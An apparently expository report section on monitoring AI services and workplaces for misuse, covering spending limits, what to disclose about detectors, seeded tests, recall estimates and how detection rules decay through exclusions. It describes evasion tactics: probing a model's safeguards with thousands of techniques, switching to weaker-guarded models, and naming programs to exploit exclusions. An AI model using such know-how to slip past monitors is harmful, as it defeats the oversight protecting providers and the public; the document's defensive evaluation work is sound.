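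Limits that apply regardless of an account's risk score are useful because they don't depend on recognising the offender. Suppose a customer normally spends $200 a day on AI and caps spending at $400 a day. A thief who used its key for three weeks could add at most about $4,200 to the bill, provided the customer's own use stayed normal. The customer can also limit what each key can do and require a second person to approve an agent's most dangerous actions.

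Some evidence suggests that such limits work. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after safeguards made the attempt less effective. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A provider should therefore protect every model that has a dangerous ability, not just the newest.

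These limits apply to everyone, including a small business that suddenly has a busy week. An attacker with thousands of accounts can also stay within the limit on each one, as the traffic attributed to Moonshot shows. Limits probably work best for providers when combined with account linking. Employers can do more with limits alone, because an employee usually has only one work account.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

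People who are monitored have a right to know the rules, but details of the detection system can help offenders avoid it. The Chinese influence operators in OpenAI's June report had studied how Facebook finds and removes false accounts and planned their work around it. An organisation can resolve most of this conflict by deciding what to disclose according to whether honest people need the information to behave well, protect their privacy or challenge a decision.

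| Information | Who should know it |
|---|---|
| What the system records, why, who may read it and how to appeal | Everyone |
| Kinds of misuse it looks for, and totals of alerts and mistakes | Everyone |
| Alert thresholds, warning signs, dates of random reviews and locations of decoys | The few people who run the system, and an independent auditor |
| Whether a particular person is under investigation | The inquiry team, until it is safe to tell the person |

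Staff should know how long the employer keeps ordinary conversations, because this affects their privacy. They don't need to know how many days of activity the software compares when it looks for patterns.

A provider can explain a decision on appeal without revealing how it detected the misuse. It can tell a banned user that it found evidence of fraud, describe the conduct and let the user respond. It doesn't have to disclose that a shared payment card led it to the account. If the decision depends entirely on a signal that the user can't see, an independent reviewer should check it.

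Keeping a particular investigation secret can also be justified. When the FBI finally suspected Hanssen, it offered him a senior post at headquarters so that it could watch him closely. But the secrecy should have an end date, because an employer that never tells people about closed inquiries has little reason to fear complaints about bad ones, as the Commerce Department's security unit showed.

Secret thresholds also don't stay secret forever. One company that was trying to copy Claude sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would work. Most failed, but it used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Providers should treat such testing as a warning sign and change their detectors when they see it. Employers should also change their detectors when someone who knows the thresholds leaves the security team. In both cases the published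 rules can stay the same.

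## Testing whether the monitoring works

An organisation that keeps changing its detectors needs a way to tell whether they still work, and most insider threat programmes seem to lack one. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022), the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American trade association, reported on its informal survey of people who run such programmes. Only 32% said they could determine how effective their programme was. More than half said they were working on it. One respondent complained that their company treated the programme as a compliance matter and saw no need for more than a plan.

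### What counts of alerts and cases leave out

Programmes usually count their own activity. The Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, contains a list of seven measures, including cases opened, requests for information and referrals to the police. The Commerce Department's security unit, with almost 2,000 open cases, would have looked excellent by these measures. A rise in cases is as hard to interpret as a rise in bans.

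The slides also suggest measuring the average time between a harmful act and its discovery. This is more useful, but it leaves out undiscovered cases. A programme that missed all patient thieves would have a short average time to discovery, which would increase when it finally caught one.

INSA warns against counting things that don't help anyone make a decision, but an example in its guide shows how hard this is. An imaginary company notices more attempts to connect USB sticks to its computers. It clarifies its policy and trains its staff, and attempts fall by 25%. The training may have worked, or some people may have started uploading the files to a website instead. The company can't tell without checking the other ways files could leave.

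Greitzer and Ferryman propose a fairer test in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (2013). The people a system ranks as most worrying, perhaps 50 of them, are mixed with 50 chosen at random, and experts who don't know which is which pick out those who deserve a closer look. In the paper's example, the experts pick 24 of the flagged people and one of the others, so reviewers working at random would have to examine 24 times as many people to find the same number.

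Any organisation with a few experienced reviewers can run this test, but the ratio is unstable. If the experts had picked three people from the random group instead of one, the ratio would have been eight. The experts also judge who looks worrying, not who is harmful. Above all, the test does not measure recall, because a list can include many worrying people and still omit most of the dangerous ones.

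### How far random review can go

An organisation can estimate recall by checking a random sample of the cases it didn't flag, but this works only if the harm is fairly common.

Suppose a provider's reviewers read the records of 3,000 unflagged accounts and find nothing harmful. If a share p of all unflagged accounts were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The provider can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of its unflagged accounts are harmful. Among a million unflagged accounts, about 1,000 could still be harmful. To lower that limit to 100, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 accounts and find nothing. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours.

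Employers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Few have 10,000 staff, and Greitzer and Ferryman calculate that even a random sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no threats if one person in 10,000 is a threat.

Random review is much better for measuring everyday carelessness. Suppose staff have 10,000 chatbot conversations a week, and a filter for client data flags 200, of which 150 contain some. Reviewers then check 300 unflagged conversations, with names hidden, and find client data in six. If the same 2% rate holds across the 9,800 unflagged conversations, the filter caught 150 cases and missed about 196, a recall of about 43%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% range is wide, from roughly 26% to 67%. Even at the top of that range, the filter misses a third of the leaks, which is enough to justify improving it.

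### Seeded tests in real workplaces

When a harm is rare, an organisation has to supply its own test cases. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a large trial of this kind at a company whose name is secret. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes the results for September and October 2012.

Software recorded the log-ins, emails, file use, printing and web visits of about 5,500 employees, roughly 5.5 million actions a day. An independent team led by Carnegie Mellon's insider threat specialists wrote scenarios based on real cases, then added simulated actions to the records of real employees whose normal work fitted the roles in those scenarios. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal their employer's intellectual property and start a new company. The researchers who built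 the detectors learned which employees were involved only after they submitted their results.

In September, 13 employees had simulated malicious activity in their records, on 98 employee-days (one employee's activity on one day). Each detector ranked all the month's employee-days from most to least suspicious. Senator and colleagues scored each ranking by how reliably it put malicious days above innocent ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

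| Detector | Ranking score | Malicious days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General search for unusual behaviour | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Search for the leader of a group of thieves | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The general detector has a much better score, but analysts with time to check 500 employee-days would have found only three malicious ones with it and 43 with the specialised detector. The specialised detector also benefited from luck, because its designers had imagined a plot much like the one the testers chose.

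*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, reports on 16 months of data from the trial, with 54 simulated cases based on 28 scenarios. A method that combined several detectors into one ranking scored 0.85 on average, and did just as well in the second half of the trial, when the testers introduced 15 new scenarios. This is encouraging evidence that software can detect schemes its designers did not foresee. Combining detectors was also safer than choosing one based on a single month's results. The detector that did best in May 2013 scored well below the combined method over the whole trial.

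The trial could not show how many real offenders the system would catch. Nobody knew whether any of the 5,500 employees were stealing, and the researchers treated all genuine activity as innocent. Goldberg and colleagues accept that they could not measure true precision, recall or false alarm rates, only how well the system found the simulated cases. Each scenario lasted no more than a month, so the test excluded slower offenders such as Snowden. About a third of known insider cases take longer than a month.

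### What went wrong in the Oxford trials

Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested their own detector in three multinational companies. In *Insider-threat detection* (2022), they report that it produced far too many alerts at first, partly because they had switched on many kinds of alert to compare them. At one company, 29,492 of 33,542 users (88%) set off at least one alert within 30 days, so the alerts did little to narrow the search.

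Only one of the companies had staged any attacks. Its staff had acted out eight scenarios that imitated past insider attacks, and the detector found one of the eight culprits, who set off five serious alerts in a day. The other seven cases were not fair tests, because the data was missing or the attack fell in the period when the system was learning what normal behaviour looked like. One success in one fair test is compatible with almost any level of recall. The researchers had also designed some of the alerts with the staged attacks in mind, so this was an easier test than DARPA's.

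Ignoring the seven other cases is fair when judging the software but not when judging a company's monitoring as a whole, because a real saboteur whose records never reached the detector would also have escaped. An organisation that runs a seeded test should count such cases as misses and record the cause of each, since the remedies differ. An engineer has to fix a missing log, whereas better training or more reviewers are needed if a reviewer closed an alert too soon.

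The other two companies could not supply known cases. At one, analysts investigated an employee who had decrypted more than 35,000 files, and were worried that they had not noticed this earlier. The employee was copying harmless files to other drives for work. At the other, privacy concerns stopped analysts from giving feedback on individual alerts. Erola and colleagues could therefore show that many alerts pointed to odd behaviour, but not that they pointed to wrongdoing.

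### Why real offenders may be harder to find

A seeded test measures how well a system finds what the testers thought of. In the DARPA trial, a detector for unusual web use did badly because the scenarios involved little web use. It might have done well against thieves who used the web more. Senator and colleagues write that "the metrics are only as perceptive as the ground truth they employ". Flynt similarly criticises the CERT dataset for containing a narrower range of behaviour than security teams face.

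Simulated cases can also stand out for the wrong reasons. Greitzer and Ferryman describe a test of software that looked for worrying personality traits in the emails of 167 people. The testers added writing by six spies and criminals, including Benedict Arnold, from the American Revolution, and the software ranked those six as the most neurotic. But Arnold's eighteenth-century writing would stand out among office emails whatever his personality, and Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge that the added texts differed from the emails in format and period. An AI provider would make the same mistake if its testers opened all their accounts on the same afternoon and paid with the same company card.

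Testers have less at stake than real offenders, and usually less time. The Google employees who tested Facade had two weeks. A provider can make its test harder by giving testers several months, letting them read everything it publishes about its monitoring and paying them more if they avoid detection. Even then, they are unlikely to match a well-funded intelligence service, so the provider should expect lower recall against the most capable offenders than it measured in the test.

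The provider should also report recall separately for careless and careful behaviour. Suppose testers run 50 careless accounts and 50 careful ones, and the provider finds 45 of the careless and 10 of the careful, for an overall recall of 55%. If four out of five real offenders are careful, the provider will find only about 34% of them (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%). Small tests also give imprecise estimates. If a system finds 20 of 25 seeded cases, its recall on cases of that kind could plausibly be from 59% to 93%.

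The test should include the people who review alerts, and they should not know which cases are simulated. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the simulated cases and intervene before one leads to discipline or a police report. An employer can ask volunteers to leak invented client files and give them written permission that specifies the dates and methods. The written permission is there so that a real thief can't claim to have been testing security, as the FBI agent and spy Robert Hanssen did after breaking into a colleague's computer.

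### How detection rules weaken over time

A system that passes its first test can get worse without anyone deciding to weaken it. When a rule produces too many false alarms, an analyst usually adds an exclusion, which makes the rule skip a certain program, folder or user. Each exclusion may be sensible when it is added, but people seldom remove it later.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) measured how often exclusions were added and removed in SigmaHQ, a public collection of security rules that many organisations use. Across nine years and 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular kind of attack.

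One rule looks for programs that load a Windows component used by both backup software and ransomware. In October 2022, exclusions were added for two whole folders of installed programs, with a note that each organisation should replace them with exclusions for the exact programs it used. The folder exclusions were still there three and a half years later.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a plausible explanation. Analysts revisit a rule when it raises an alert, but an exclusion stops the alerts that would have led them to reconsider it. Some exclusions are also easy to exploit. For about 64% of those based on a file's name or location, a user without special access could get any program excluded by giving it the right name.

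The study has limits. Its software for recognising exclusions was right about 83% of the time when one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The study examined a public collection rather than a working security system, and companies may prune their own copies. It also does not show that attackers used any of these gaps or that particular exclusions were mistakes.

The same thing could easily happen in AI monitoring. A provider that gets many false alarms from a security training company may set its classifier to ignore conversations that mention a training exercise, but anyone can mention one. An exclusion tied to the company's verified account would be much harder to abuse, though the provider should still watch for signs that the account has been stolen.

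Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving exclusions an expiry or review date, so that somebody has to decide to keep them. An organisation can add seeded cases that fit its broadest exclusions, to see what those exclusions hide. It should also repeat its tests after any large change, such as adopting a new model or a new kind of agent, or moving the logs to another system. Each round needs some new cases, because engineers will gradually tune the detectors to the old ones if the same set is used every time.

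### A scorecard

Six measures cover most of what a provider or an employer needs to know.

| Measure | AI provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on seeded tests | Share of simulated offenders that reviewers identify, for each kind of serious misuse | Share of staged leaks that reviewers identify, including leaks through agents |
| Precision after review | Share of flagged accounts where a second reviewer confirms misuse | Share of alerts that still look like a breach after the employee has explained |
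| Time to action | Median time from the first harmful request to a restriction | Median time from a staged leak to someone removing access or calling the employee |
| Appeals upheld | Successful appeals for each type of ban, plus errors in a sample of bans that nobody appealed | Findings overturned on appeal, and inquiries that cleared the employee |
| Access to logs | How often staff opened conversations, and how often without a valid reason | The same, plus managers' requests to see conversations |
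| Signs of chilling | Changes in lawful but sensitive questions after a privacy notice, using anonymous totals | Shifts to public AI sites, fewer reports to the ethics line, and anonymous surveys |

The time to action should count seeded cases that nobody found as the slowest. The median can still be calculated as long as reviewers find more than half of the seeded cases.

No single measure is safe to use as a target. A security team can raise its precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, or act faster by closing difficult alerts unread, but either would lower recall. Managers should therefore look at the measures together. They should also keep seeded results separate from real ones, because mixing them will make the real figures look better than they are.

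### Who should check the results

The team that runs the monitoring shouldn't be the one to evaluate it. Official audits of American insider threat programmes mostly checked whether controls were installed. An auditor of AI monitoring should also run a seeded test, choose some of the cases without telling the security team, and inspect a random sample of closed alerts and of access to the logs.

A large provider's auditor should be an outside organisation that reports to the board and gets the same fee whatever it finds. A public body may be able to use an inspector general. A small employer could pay an outside security specialist for a few days a year, with its lawyer present when the specialist reads anything private. Auditing gives one more person access to people's conversations, so the auditor should start with the seeded cases and access records, and open real conversations only on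 the organisation's own systems.

Providers should publish their recall for each broad kind of misuse, with the number of seeded cases and the range of uncertainty. They should also publish the other five measures and the auditor's opinion. They should keep the scenarios and the tricks that worked secret, at least until they have fixed the weakness. Customers deciding how far to rely on the monitoring need to know if it misses most of the misuse it is meant to detect. If a provider fears that publishing a recall of 30% would encourage criminals, rounding the figures and delaying them by a few months would reduce that risk.

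An employer can share a shorter version with its staff and their representatives. In a small firm, "one inquiry in the sales department" might identify someone, so the shorter version should combine figures from several years or leave out the department.

### Results that should narrow or end the monitoring

An organisation should decide before monitoring starts which results would lead it to monitor less, because almost any result can later seem to justify monitoring more. People can take low recall as a sign that the system needs more data, high recall as a sign that it works, and an absence of cases as a sign that people are afraid to misbehave.

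An employer can test a less intrusive version of its monitoring on the same seeded cases. Suppose a system that logs full conversations finds 21 of 30 staged leaks, and one that keeps only matching passages finds 20. The employer should run a second round to check that the small gap wasn't luck. If the gap stays that small, the employer should stop keeping everyone's full conversations.

If staff repeatedly open logged conversations without a valid reason, the employer should block their access to the log until it has fixed the access controls. If many employees move to personal AI accounts after the monitoring begins, the employer should narrow the monitoring or improve the approved tool, then measure again.

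If recall is poor, the organisation should first look for missing logs, broad exclusions and overworked reviewers, because collecting more data won't fix any of these. If the monitoring fails a second test after repairs, and finds little that colleagues' reports and simple access controls would miss, an employer should end it. A provider that can't detect misuse of a dangerous ability should instead restrict that ability to a smaller group of verified users until its detection improves, because switching off the monitoring would leave the danger in place.

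When misuse is as rare as sabotage or a biological attack, a year without a real case doesn't justify ending the monitoring, but it doesn't show that the monitoring works either. The monitoring should have an expiry date, as exclusions should. It should stop on that date unless someone outside the security team has read the latest test results and signed a renewal.
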